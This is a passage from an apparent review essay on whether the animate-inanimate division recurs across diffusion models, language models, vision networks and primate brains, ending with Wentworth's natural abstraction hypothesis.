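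Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. A category could be present in the half-finished picture, in the intermediate layers of the network that removes the noise, or in a text prompt. Stable Diffusion, a family of these models, takes prompts, so the word "dog" gives it a category defined by people before the picture shows anything. Unconditional models, which receive neither labels nor prompts, are a better test of premise 3, although people still chose their training photographs.

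### The order in which a diffusion model settles a picture

To find out when a picture's category becomes fixed, researchers can copy a half-finished picture and complete each copy with different random noise. If nearly every copy ends as a horse, the category was already settled when the copies were made.

*Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula for this moment. The noising process starts from a clean picture at *t* = 0. By time *t*, it has multiplied the picture's values by *e*^(−*t*) and added noise with variance 1 − *e*^(−2*t*). Generation runs this process backwards, so a larger *t* means an earlier stage of generation.

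Let Λ be the variance of the training pictures along their first principal component, which is also the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix. At time *t* this variance has shrunk to Λ*e*^(−2*t*), while the noise has a variance close to 1 in every direction. The component emerges from the noise roughly when the two are equal:

Λ*e*^(−2*t*ₛ) = 1, so *t*ₛ = ½ ln Λ.

*Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) derives the same logarithmic relationship for data made of discrete symbols.

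Biroli and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of pictures, each with two classes. For horses and cars, Λ was 16.72, so *t*ₛ was 1.41. At that time, the half-finished picture contained the final one at about 24% of its full strength. In all five sets, the probability that two copies would end in the same class rose from one half to one around the predicted time.

Horses and cars differ in animacy, and so do the lesser pandas and seashores in two of the other sets. But a model that has seen only horses and cars could separate them by any difference. Churches and conference rooms, which are both inanimate, gave a similar curve, so the result doesn't depend on animacy.

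In *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, Khilar (2026) used an unconditional model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. He paused the generation of 320 pictures at 12 noise levels each and completed each picture 12 times from every pause. He counted a question as settled at a noise level when at least 11 of the 12 results agreed with the picture's original outcome at that level and all lower ones. Whether a picture showed an animal or a vehicle was settled at about twice the noise level at which its exact class was, and therefore earlier in generation.

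This is the most direct evidence that an image generator separates animals from other things early, but part of the result is guaranteed. If 11 of 12 copies end as horses, at least 11 end as animals, so the model can't settle the broad category after the narrow one. The same would be true of an arbitrary grouping, such as frogs, ships and cats against everything else. The size of the gap between broad and narrow is therefore informative only when compared with the gap for other groupings. For example, aeroplanes and ships often appear against blue backgrounds, so the model might settle the background before it settles whether the picture shows an animal. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) describes separate, narrow periods in which features such as the class or the background colour emerge.

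The mix of training pictures also affects the order. Causin and Marta (2026) show in *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models* that real splits are usually lopsided. The undecided pictures drift towards one class, and the other appears later as a separate group. They confirmed this with pairs of classes from a collection of clothing pictures, where the split was symmetrical, as the simplest theory assumes, only when they made the data symmetrical. According to Khilar's analysis, a more unequal mix of two classes delays the split. A collection with few animals could therefore make the animate-inanimate division appear later, even if the animals and objects themselves were the same.

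### Details that outlast the category

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, found that generation does not run strictly from coarse to fine. They added varying amounts of noise to ImageNet photographs and had an unconditional model remove it. With a little noise, only details changed. At about the middle of the noising process, the class of the resulting picture changed abruptly.

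Beyond that point, the new picture showed something else but kept some details of the original. A leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, or a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. A car became a sofa whose armrests had the shape of the headlights. The researchers compared the original and new pictures in each layer of a recognition network. Similarity in the last layer, which reflects the class, dropped sharply, while similarity in the early layers declined smoothly and ended up higher.

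Sclocchi and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a mathematical model where each class generates large parts, each part generates smaller ones, and so on. In that model too, the class suddenly becomes unrecoverable at a certain noise level, but the details have no such threshold.

If a detail survives more noise than the class does, the model must be able to settle that detail before the class. For example, a patch of black spots could be in place before the picture becomes a leopard or a butterfly. In these examples, the leopard changes into other animals and the car into another object. This might suggest that animacy survives more noise than the exact class, but there are too few examples to establish it. The similarity scores combine all the features in a layer, so they don't separate animacy from the other features.

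### Whether animacy is the largest component in pixels

The formula of Biroli and colleagues gives the time at which the largest component emerges. This is also the time at which the class is determined only if that component is the difference between the classes. They state this assumption and chose pairs of very different classes to suit it. They also calculated Λ from only one of the three colour channels, so it mostly reflects patterns of light and dark.

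The largest principal components of ordinary photographs are almost certainly brightness and layout. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that coarse patterns of light and dark survive more noise than fine ones because they account for more of the variation in images. Khilar looked for straight lines through pixel space that would separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, but even along the best lines, the classes overlapped too much for the pictures to form two groups. If no direction separates two classes cleanly, the first principal component can't either.

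An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose pictures have 1,000 pixels, and their overall brightness varies with a standard deviation of 0.3. The variance along the brightness direction is then 1,000 × 0.3² = 90. Suppose also that half of the pictures show animals and half show objects. Each pixel in the animal pictures is 0.1 above or below the average, in a fixed pattern, and the object pictures have the opposite pattern. The variance along this direction is 1,000 × 0.1² = 10. Brightness emerges at *t* = ½ ln 90 = 2.25, when the picture is at 11% of its full strength. Animacy emerges at *t* = ½ ln 10 = 1.15, when the picture is at 32%.

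Brightness varies continuously, so it emerges without splitting the pictures into two groups. *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance* (2026) accounts for this by making the moment of commitment depend on the distance between the groups rather than the variation within them. In the example, the formula gives the right time for animacy when it uses 10, but the wrong time when it uses the largest eigenvalue, 90.

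A trained network can also use nonlinear combinations of pixels, which is presumably how Khilar's model separated vehicles from animals. Animacy could therefore be the first division among categories of object, but brightness and layout are much more likely to be the first features an image generator determines.

### Inside Stable Diffusion

No published study appears to have used representational similarity analysis to measure the animate-inanimate division inside an image generator. The nearest substitute is a comparison of a generator's internal representations with people's odd-one-out choices. To make this comparison, Linhardt, Morik and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models*, added noise to photographs from the THINGS database, ran them through three versions of Stable Diffusion and recorded the activation patterns in each layer.

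Without a prompt, Stable Diffusion's best layers agreed with people on 43% to 45% of triplets, well below the ceiling of about 67%. Self-supervised networks that learned only from ImageNet had similar scores, although Stable Diffusion learned from far more pictures. Adding an adjustable layer, like the one in AligNet, raised the scores, so here too the network captured some of the broad similarities but gave them the wrong weight.

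Linhardt and colleagues then tried to predict 45 dimensions of human similarity from the patterns. Most dimensions could be predicted until the noise reached about 40% of its maximum, after which the predictions got worse. Green and yellow became slightly easier to predict up to 80%, and the innermost layers carried more colour information at high noise than at low. These layers therefore handle colour mostly at the start of generation, when they carry little information about what the object is.

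When the researchers added a prompt consisting of "a photo of a" and the object's name, however, agreement with people stayed roughly stable even at high noise. In version 2.1, the text vectors for the names alone agreed with people on 48% of triplets, more than any layer did when given only the picture. Much of the human-like structure at the start of generation can therefore come from the words, so a study that found an early animate-inanimate division in a prompted model would need to rule out the prompt as its source.

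### Generators and brain recordings

Several teams have compared generators directly with the brain, but none of them set out to test animacy.

Dado and colleagues showed a macaque pictures from two StyleGAN models, one for faces and one for ImageNet categories, while 960 electrodes recorded activity in V1, V4 and IT. For each electrode, they predicted the response from the generator's vectors. The *w* vectors predicted responses better than the *z* vectors or vectors from CLIP. For the ImageNet pictures, the average correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.40 in V1, 0.47 in V4 and 0.56 in IT. Features from the recognition network VGG-16 generally predicted the responses better than the *w* vectors did.

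The researchers also predicted *w* from the monkey's brain activity and used it to recreate the pictures. They say the recreated pictures seemed to share animacy, among other properties, with the originals, but they did not measure it. They describe GANs as learning without labels, but the *w* vectors for the ImageNet pictures came from a network that received the class as well as random numbers. Some of the match with IT could therefore come from human categories.

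Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, used neurons to steer two image generators: BigGAN, which produces realistic objects, and DeePSim, which produces mostly textures. They showed macaques generated pictures, kept the latent vectors of those that made a chosen neuron or small group of neurons fire most, varied these vectors and repeated the process. They counted a run as successful if the firing rate rose significantly.

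| Area | Success with objects (BigGAN) | Success with textures (DeePSim) |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| V4 | 20 of 38 | 37 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 65 of 106 | 67 of 106 |

In posterior IT (the back part of IT), the two generators often produced different pictures that shared a detail. At one site, BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass and DeePSim produced a brown curved surface, and both evoked about the same firing rate. The curve of the bird's neck may have been enough to evoke the response. A researcher using only BigGAN might have concluded that these neurons respond to animals. Responses in posterior IT also favoured textures at first and objects later, so the preference one finds depends on when one measures.

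This experiment compared objects with textures, not animals with other objects, and it did not cover the front part of IT, where Kiani and colleagues had found the animate-inanimate tree. It still supports the suspicion that simple shapes explain some apparent responses to animals.

Researchers have used human brain scans to steer diffusion models. In *Leveraging Vision and Language Generative Models to Understand the Visual Cortex*, Luo, Henderson and colleagues (2024) generated pictures that a model of the brain predicted would strongly activate a chosen region. The pictures for category-selective regions clearly showed the categories those regions respond to. The method could show what the animal side of VTC responds to most, but Luo and colleagues applied it to narrower regions and did not compare animate with inanimate things.

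Ozcelik, Choksi and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstruction of Perceived Images from fMRI Patterns and Semantic Brain Exploration*, recreated pictures from the brain scans of five people. Their generator used features from a self-supervised network instead of labels. For a photograph of a goat, it produced horned animals of no clear species, as one would expect if the scans carried more information about the broad category than about the species. But the generator can also fill gaps in the brain data with whatever it learned to produce in training. Wang and Ponce found that BigGAN, which has the same design, tended to produce object-like pictures whatever photograph they tried to reproduce. An animal in the output is therefore weak evidence of an animal category in the brain.

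### Odd-one-out judgements by language models

A language model can do the odd-one-out task with object names instead of pictures. The third object provides context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example that people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, but not if it is wine. Over many triplets, the choices show which similarities matter most.

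*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a large study of this kind by Changde Du and colleagues. They analysed 4.7 million judgements about the 1,854 objects in THINGS, made by people and two models that are now several generations old. ChatGPT-3.5 worked from text, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 could also process pictures. The researchers reduced each group's judgements to 66 dimensions. The models' dimensions included an "animal-related" one, and their overall structure matched both the human dimensions and activity in brain areas for faces and places.

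The rank of the animal dimension is less clear. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists the 66 dimensions derived from people's judgements, with "animal-related" third, after "metallic or artificial" and "food-related", and "body-related or people-related" ninth. The list doesn't state how it is ordered, and it describes people, not the models.

A rank from this method would not settle premise 3 anyway. The method gives each object a score of zero or more on every dimension, so one dimension can't have animals at one end and inanimate objects at the other. A strong animate-inanimate division would have to show up as several dimensions, such as "animal-related", "people-related" and "metallic or artificial". To measure the division's size, researchers would need to combine these dimensions, for instance by running the predicted similarities through a clustering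 program.

A model's answers also show only part of what it represents. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) tested GPT-3, an early large language model. A three-dimensional map fitted to its odd-one-out choices predicted its other choices 78% of the time, about as well as such a map does for people. But the paper argues that the model's answers to different kinds of question, unlike people's, did not reflect one consistent structure. Newer models may be more consistent, and recent versions of Gemini came close to people on the Levels triplets.

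*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used representations from language models trained only on text. These predicted which of three pictured objects people would pick as the odd one out, though less accurately than the ceiling of about 68%. They seemed to differ from people most on dimensions tied to appearance. So text alone carries much of the structure in people's judgements about pictures. That structure may include animacy, but overall accuracy does not show how much of the structure animacy accounts for.

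### "Animal" and "plant" among word vectors

Language models represent words as vectors, and researchers can examine the main dimensions of these vectors as they do for pictures. Across a whole vocabulary, the main dimensions may not concern objects. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that, for a collection of simple stories, the first two dimensions together picked out verbs. Broad categories also formed before narrow ones, as in the theory of Saxe and colleagues.

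Among words for living things, the contrast between animals and plants is much more prominent. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain this with a simple statistic. They used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, with "owl" under "bird", "bird" under "animal" and "animal" under "organism". Words that are closer in the hierarchy occur near each other more often in text. If *d* is the number of steps between two words, the following curve approximates how strongly they are associated:

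*f*(*d*) = 1.967*e*^(−1.235*d*).

In a hierarchy of the seven words "organism", "plant", "animal", "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", "bird" and "animal" are one step apart and have an association of 0.57, while "bird" and "tree" are four steps apart and have an association of 0.01. In the table of all these associations, the component with the largest eigenvalue, 3.47, gives every word the same sign, so it does not divide them. The next component, with an eigenvalue of 2.71, separates "animal", "bird" and "fish" from "plant", "flower" and "tree". The two after that, both with an eigenvalue of 1.80, separate "bird" from "fish" and "flower" from "tree".

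Nava and Wyart proved that broad splits come before narrow ones in any balanced two-way hierarchy, as long as the association is positive and falls with distance. They found the predicted order in word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from how often words occur together, and in the vectors that Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, uses to score possible next words.

This ranks the animal-plant contrast high for a reason that has little to do with animals. The pattern also appeared in hierarchies of words for mental things, which have a different first division. The division between animals and plants comes first in this example because the researchers began with "organism".

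Kiho Park and colleagues had proposed a different explanation for such hierarchies. They reasoned that a model should be able to replace a bird with a fish without changing whether the text is about an animal, so the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "animal" should be at a right angle to the vector for "animal". Nava and Wyart found nearly right angles in Gemma, but they also found them in vectors calculated from the curve alone. The angles are therefore poor evidence that a model has a special mechanism for handling categories.

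WordNet also places the main boundary differently from visual cortex, grouping plants and animals under "organism", apart from tools and vehicles. If words for manufactured things follow the same statistics, the first division among names of things would be between living and non-living, with an oak on the same side as a dog. In Jozwik and colleagues' experiment, being alive was the only property that matched no part of the visual system. Testing animals, plants and tools in one set could show whether language models and visual cortex divide things in the same place.

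## How far networks agree and how independent they are

Language models learn from text and image networks learn from photographs, so any agreement between them can't come from shared pictures. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that such agreement exists and grows as networks become larger and more capable. They proposed that networks with different designs, training goals and kinds of data are converging on one "statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the hypothesis is that capable networks recover the reality that produces them.

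To measure agreement between two networks, the researchers take a picture and list its nearest neighbours in each network, meaning the pictures that evoke the most similar patterns. They then calculate the share of neighbours that appear on both lists. If each list has ten pictures and three appear on both, the share is 0.3. The score is the average share across pictures.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image networks. Those that did well on many visual tasks resembled one another, while the weaker ones varied more. They then gave image networks pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. For each item, they compared its nearest neighbours, the items a network represents as most similar to it. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image networks. But the score reached only 0.16, which means that fewer than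 two neighbours in ten were the same. They leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

### Why pictures and text might lead to the same similarities

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for convergence in an idealised world. It concerns networks that learn to tell observations made close together in time from observations paired at random. Under their assumptions, the similarity such a network gives to two observations *a* and *b* ends up as

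*S*(*a*, *b*) = ln[*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] + constant,

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur together, and *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) are the probabilities of each.

As a simplified example, suppose a dog is in view 1% of the time, a leash 2% of the time and both 0.5% of the time. If they appeared independently, both would be in view 0.02% of the time. They appear together 25 times as often, so the logarithm of the ratio is ln 25 ≈ 3.2.

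The argument holds only if every event has exactly one picture and one description, neither shared with any other event. The probabilities are then the same in photographs and in text, so both kinds of network learn the same similarities. Real captions, however, leave things out. Suppose people mention a leash in only one in ten of the scenes where it appears with a dog, but in every scene where it appears without a dog. "Leash" then occurs with "dog" 0.05% of the time and 1.55% of the time overall, and the logarithm falls to 1.2. Fuller descriptions should reduce this distortion, and Huh and colleagues found that language models agreed more with image networks when the captions were more detailed.

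The theory that things are represented as similar when they occur together doesn't predict a division by animacy, even if it is correct. It would put a dog closer to a leash than to a lizard. Animals would form a group only if they tended to occur near other animals.

### Agreement about neighbours and about distances

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that the size of a network can inflate its similarity scores. When layers have many units and researchers test few pictures, even random patterns appear to agree on some measures. One of these is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the pairwise similarities in two networks. Depth can also inflate scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons,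 and two with 48 layers each allow 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances of a lucky match.

To correct for both effects, the researchers shuffle the items in one network many times, so that any agreement left is due to chance. They find the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed, and convert the real score *s* to

corrected score = max((*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

If *s* is 0.50 and τ is 0.40, the corrected score is 0.17. When a study reports the best pair of layers, the correction also uses the best pair from every shuffle.

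Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairings of an image network with a language model. It lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that capable networks converge on which things are neighbours, but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

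Two networks can agree perfectly about nearest neighbours and still differ in whether they separate animals from everything else, because a first division depends on large distances. For example, both networks might have a dog and a wolf as nearest neighbours, and likewise a lizard and a snake, a fern and some moss, and a hammer and a mallet. But one might place the lizard and the snake near the dog and the wolf, while the other places them near the fern and the moss. Only the first would have a group that contains all the animals and nothing else.

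*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) allows for more agreement in large-scale structure. Its global measure compares the skeletons of links that connect all the items in each network. When the measure tolerated moderate differences in similarity, larger image networks generally showed stronger alignment. With less tolerance, alignment weakened and size mattered less. A shared skeleton could include a division by animacy, but the overall score doesn't show whether it does.

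Gröger and colleagues' corrected comparisons all pair language models with networks that process images or video. Two image networks have more in common than such a pair, and might agree on distances as well as neighbours.

Other critics object to the philosophical claim. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that representations of pictures and text align, but argues that networks' representations can't converge on the probabilities of events in the world because those probabilities are not themselves a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from the philosophy of mind. If a mental state occurs in response to horses and also to cows on dark nights, these correlations don't settle whether it represents horses or "horses or cows on dark nights". The cow-shaped mug raises the same problem, because a network's responses to ordinary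 photographs don't show whether it represents animals or things that look like animals.

### Dimensions that recur

Chen and Bonner divided the activity in each layer of image networks into individual dimensions, called principal components, and tested how well weighted sums of other networks' activity predicted each component. The trained networks were 20 copies of one design with different starting weights, 19 networks of different designs, and nine of one design trained on different tasks. Most of their more than 200,000 components were specific to one network, but a small set recurred in all the networks compared.

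The researchers also tried to predict the components from brain scans of eight people who had viewed 872 photographs. The components that recurred across networks were the easiest to predict, and hardly any matched the brain without being shared. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal components had little effect on its representational similarity to the brain. According to Mahner and colleagues, Hosseini and colleagues also found in 2024 that structure shared across networks matches human visual cortex better than structure specific to one network.

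When Chen and Bonner made a two-dimensional map of photographs using the 100 most universal components of a late layer, animals formed one cluster, and food and sports formed others. So the networks share some information about animals. But the map doesn't rank the clusters, and linear prediction doesn't show how prominent a component is in the other networks.

### Fifty dimensions from each of 162 networks

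Mahner and colleagues used a stricter test, which requires a dimension in one network to have a single counterpart in another. From each of their 162 networks, they took the patterns for 22,248 photographs and calculated a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair. They then approximated the resulting table *S* with 50 dimensions:

*S* ≈ *WW*ᵀ.

Each row of *W* holds one photograph's scores on the 50 dimensions, and no score is negative. Two photographs are similar if they have high scores on the same dimensions.

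For every pair of networks, the researchers matched the dimensions one to one, choosing the arrangement with the highest total agreement. If *u* and *v* are the lists of photograph scores on two matched dimensions, their agreement is the squared cosine

(*u* · *v*)² / (|*u*|²|*v*|²).

Suppose the photographs show a dog, a parrot, a hammer and a boot, and the scores are (3, 2, 0, 0) in one network and (2, 3, 0, 0) in the other. The agreement is 12²/(13 × 13) = 0.85. Because no scores are negative, even unrelated dimensions agree somewhat, so the researchers estimate chance agreement by shuffling the photographs. If chance agreement is 0.25, the corrected agreement is (0.85 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.80. A dimension's universality is its average corrected agreement with its counterparts in the other 161 networks.

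The 8,100 dimensions had scores from almost 0 to 0.54. The researchers also recalculated the 50 dimensions of the same network from different random starting points. The median agreement between these repetitions was 0.84, which serves as a typical ceiling for the scores. The most universal dimension reached 64% of this ceiling, and the average dimension, at about 0.20, reached less than a quarter. The ceiling would be lower if it included the differences that arise from training the same network again.

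To find out what the dimensions meant, the researchers showed people the 64 photographs that scored highest on each of 1,059 representative dimensions and asked whether the photographs shared a concept, an appearance, both or neither. People found nothing in common among the photographs for 78% of the least universal dimensions, but for only 4% of the most universal ones. About 80% of the most universal dimensions had a shared concept, with or without a shared appearance. Two measures that don't rely on human raters, one based on word vectors and the other on the WordNet hierarchy, gave the same overall result.

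Networks with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting the activity of macaque IT (*r* = 0.74) and people's odd-one-out choices (*r* = 0.76). Within a network, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42% of these choices on average, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. The difference was consistent across networks but not large.

A dimension's universality had almost no relation to its size (a correlation of 0.01). The researchers measured size by removing each dimension in turn and recording how much worse the remaining 49 reproduced the similarity table. A dimension can therefore recur in many networks without being prominent in any of them, so finding a dimension for animals in every network would not show that animacy is the first division in any of them.

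Mahner and colleagues mention animals, food and household objects as examples of the concepts that dimensions capture, but they do not rank the animal dimensions by universality or size. Such an analysis is possible because they have published the dimensions of all 162 networks. As with the odd-one-out dimensions, no single dimension would capture the animate-inanimate division, but someone could combine the dimensions for animals and people, measure how much of each similarity table they explain, and do the same for food, vehicles or colours.

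Average universality also varied by layer, from 0.38 a tenth of the way through the networks to 0.20 in the next-to-last layer. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers scored each depth against the same depth in other networks. But they suggest that networks agree most about the simple features in early layers, where raters judged only 3% of the dimensions to be purely conceptual. In human visual cortex, the animate-inanimate division arises mainly in later processing.

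### What the systems have in common

Premise 4 holds that the systems reached the division independently. If they did not, counting networks overstates the evidence. Suppose *n* networks share influences that make their results correlate with one another at *r*. A standard formula from statistics gives the number of independent networks that would provide as much evidence:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

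If the correlation between networks were 0.2 (an invented figure), 162 networks would provide about as much evidence as five independent ones, and a million would still provide only as much as five. More networks of the same sort would add almost nothing, so it is better to look for networks that share fewer influences.

The most obvious influence the networks share is their training photographs. At least 64 of the 162 networks learned to label the same collection, ImageNet. People took these photographs to show something, so the object is usually in the centre and easy to distinguish from the background, as Gong and colleagues note. A camera that nobody aimed would produce many pictures of floors, walls and parts of things.

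People also chose the labels. Gong and colleagues classified 410 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories as animate, including about 130 kinds of dog, and the other 590 as inanimate. This nearly even split makes animacy useful for labelling, because a yes-or-no question provides the most information, one bit, when both answers are equally common. Asking whether something is animate provides 0.98 bits with this split, but would provide only 0.47 if 100 categories were animate. Even so, the label-trained networks in the Levels tests did not seem to divide ordinary photographs mainly by animacy.

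Captions also reflect how people see pictures and what they think is worth mentioning. A language model and an image network can therefore agree because people influenced both the text and the choice of photographs. In tests by Huh and colleagues, CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with text, agreed with language models more than the other image networks did. CLIP's agreement with them fell after further training on ImageNet labels.

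The designs also share a history. Convolutional networks, which make up 99 of the 162, borrow small local filters from visual cortex. Researchers keep and publish the networks that perform well on tasks people care about. Mahner and colleagues list this selection bias among the limitations of their collection. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the field's preference for human-like performance could make networks converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

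The brains are not independent of one another either. Humans and macaques share an ancestor that lived roughly 25 to 30 million years ago. Dogs are more distant relatives and provide weaker evidence of the division, but the last common ancestor of dogs and primates was a mammal with eyes and a visual cortex. An octopus would be a more independent case, since its camera-like eyes evolved separately from those of mammals.

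A common influence weakens the argument only to the extent that it helped produce the agreement. To measure that extent, researchers have to remove or change the influence and see how much the agreement changes.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Some agreement between networks arises from the photographs and the design alone, without training. Chen and Bonner found that 20 networks with random weights also shared some components, but these matched the human brain much less closely than the components shared by trained networks.

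Mahner and colleagues tested untrained versions of 79 network designs. The untrained networks' dimensions had an average universality of 0.047 when scored against the trained networks, barely above the 0.030 for random noise. Dimensions calculated directly from the pixels scored 0.031, so the trained networks are not just reproducing the strongest patterns of colour and brightness in the photographs.

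The untrained networks, however, reached 0.223 when scored against one another, slightly more than the 0.196 among trained networks. Networks can therefore agree substantially without any learning. Training changes which dimensions networks share, and only the dimensions shared by trained networks seem relevant to monkey IT. Among untrained networks, universality had no clear relation to how well a network predicted IT activity (*r* = 0.06). It did correlate with success at predicting people's odd-one-out choices (*r* = 0.67), but that success was slight, averaging 35%.

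### Other designs, labels and photographs

Shared design is unlikely to explain most of the agreement among trained networks. Among the 64 networks trained on ImageNet's labels, Mahner and colleagues found no significant difference in universality between convolutional networks, transformers and other designs. They also scored each network against only networks from other classes of design, and its universality relative to the rest stayed similar. However, these checks did not rule out the influence of shared training photographs, because networks of all the main designs had learned from ImageNet.

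Labels and captions don't seem to be necessary for this agreement either. One study compared nine transformers trained on the same photographs, some from the pictures alone, some by pairing pictures with captions, and some by both methods. The networks that relied on captions had slightly lower universality, but the difference was not significant. Nine networks are too few to rule out a modest effect of language, but the comparison gives no sign that language is the source of the agreement.

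Self-supervised training on ImageNet uses no labels, but the choice and framing of the photographs can supply some of the same information. If a photograph shows one dog in the middle, two crops of it will usually both show the dog, and a network that learns to treat the crops alike learns something about dogs. But in a photograph of a cluttered living room, one crop might show the dog and the other a sofa.

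Training on different collections of web images makes little difference. Seven versions of CLIP that shared a design and training goal, but learned from different collections, were more similar in universality than seven networks picked at random. Their similarity is weak evidence of independence, because people put all these pictures on the web, usually for similar reasons.

Narrower collections change more. Mahner and colleagues scored four of Konkle and Alvarez's self-supervised networks, which differ only in their training photographs.

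| Training photographs | Average universality |
|---|---|
| Faces only | 0.056 |
| Scenes | 0.086 |
| OpenImages (varied objects) | 0.102 |
| ImageNet | 0.106 |

The network trained only on faces shared the least with other networks, although its training set was more than twice the size of ImageNet. This suggests that networks need varied pictures to develop the common dimensions. The evidence is limited because there is only one network of each kind, the training sets differ in size as well as content, and all four networks scored well below the average of 0.196.

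Another 25 networks in the collection were trained on Taskonomy, a set of photographs of building interiors, each for a different task, such as estimating depth or recognising objects. Their universality was also low, averaging between 0.05 and 0.12 depending on the group of tasks. Mahner and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness of the tasks. The task does matter, since the networks that classified objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions and the one that removed noise from images had the least universal. But interiors also contain few animals and little of the outdoor world. Because all 25 networks were trained on the same photographs, comparing them can't show how much of the low universality was due to the photographs.

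In 2024, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks without labels on about 200 hours of video from a camera on one child's head. The best networks for recognition reached, on average, about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, and they learned some broad categories. The experiment is more independent of human photography than of human culture. Nobody framed the objects or sorted the pictures, but the child lived in a home that adults had furnished, and homes often contain toy animals and picture books.

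AligNet training, which moves a network's similarities towards human ones, had the opposite effect to narrowing the photographs. It raised universality in eight of nine networks, from an average of 0.20 to 0.26. Human influence may make networks agree, which would count against premise 4. Alternatively, human judgements and trained networks may both reflect something in the pictures that AligNet training makes more prominent. The increase alone does not favour either explanation.

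### Testing the independence of animacy

The evidence for premise 4 is therefore mixed. The agreement does not depend on any one design, set of starting weights or kind of label, but most of the networks learned from pictures that people had selected. The comparisons of universality also all averaged over every dimension in a network, so none measured the animate-inanimate division separately. The dimensions for animals could behave differently from those for food or vehicles.

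To test directly whether the division depends on exposure to animals, researchers could train two copies of a network on photograph collections of equal size and variety, one with many animals and people and one with none. They could then show both copies new photographs of animals and objects. If only the first copy separated them strongly, the division would depend on exposure to animals, much as face patches in macaques depend on having seen faces. If both did, the division would not require this exposure, but it might still come from simpler features, since a network could learn about curves and textures from cushions and carpets. Testing with texforms and cow-shaped mugs would help to check this.

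Experiments also need to vary the share of animals in training between these extremes. The comparisons between small and large versions of ImageNet and between web collections did not vary it on purpose. A network might separate animals from objects whether animals make up 5% or 50% of its training pictures, but make this its largest division only at 50%. The division would then be robust, but its rank as the largest would depend on the share of animals in training.

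A network trained without animals would have to start from random weights and never receive a picture of an animal, a person or a toy that looks like one. Scene photographs are a poor substitute for a collection without animals, because people, dogs and birds often appear in them by accident. Retraining a general network on vehicles or musical instruments is not enough either, because it may keep what it learned earlier about animals.

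## Whether animacy is a natural abstraction

According to Premise 5, when independent learners agree, the best explanation is structure in the world. The natural abstraction hypothesis describes what that structure would be. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021) divides the hypothesis into three parts. The first, *abstractability*, is that a short summary of a system contains the information about it that matters far away. The second, *human-compatibility*, is that people's everyday concepts are such summaries. The third, *convergence*, is that many kinds of learner use these summaries too.

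A box of bouncing balls illustrates abstractability. Tiny errors in what we know about each ball grow with every collision, so its exact starting position soon stops helping us predict where the balls will be. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box remain useful for prediction indefinitely.

When brains and networks divide pictures in the same way, that is evidence for convergence but at best indirect evidence for abstractability, which is a claim about animals and objects themselves. Wentworth proposed testing abstractability by simulating a realistic system in detail and checking whether a short summary captures the information that reaches its distant parts. Nobody appears to have done this for anything like an animal. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's work in 2023 and worried that there had been no major experiments almost two years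 after he announced the project.

### Two conditions on a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, state the idea mathematically. A latent is a quantity that a learner does not observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Suppose the observations come in parts, *X*₁ to *X*ₙ. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: given Λ, the parts are independent, so none of them helps to predict another.
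- *Redundancy*: each part on its own is enough to work out Λ.

The bias of a loaded die meets only the first condition. The rolls are independent once we know the bias, but a single roll reveals little about it. The colour of a bicycle meets the second, because any small patch of the frame shows it, but it may not meet the first, because patches also share other things, such as lighting. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both. Every sizeable chunk has the same temperature, and once we know that temperature, the details of one chunk don't help predict those of another.

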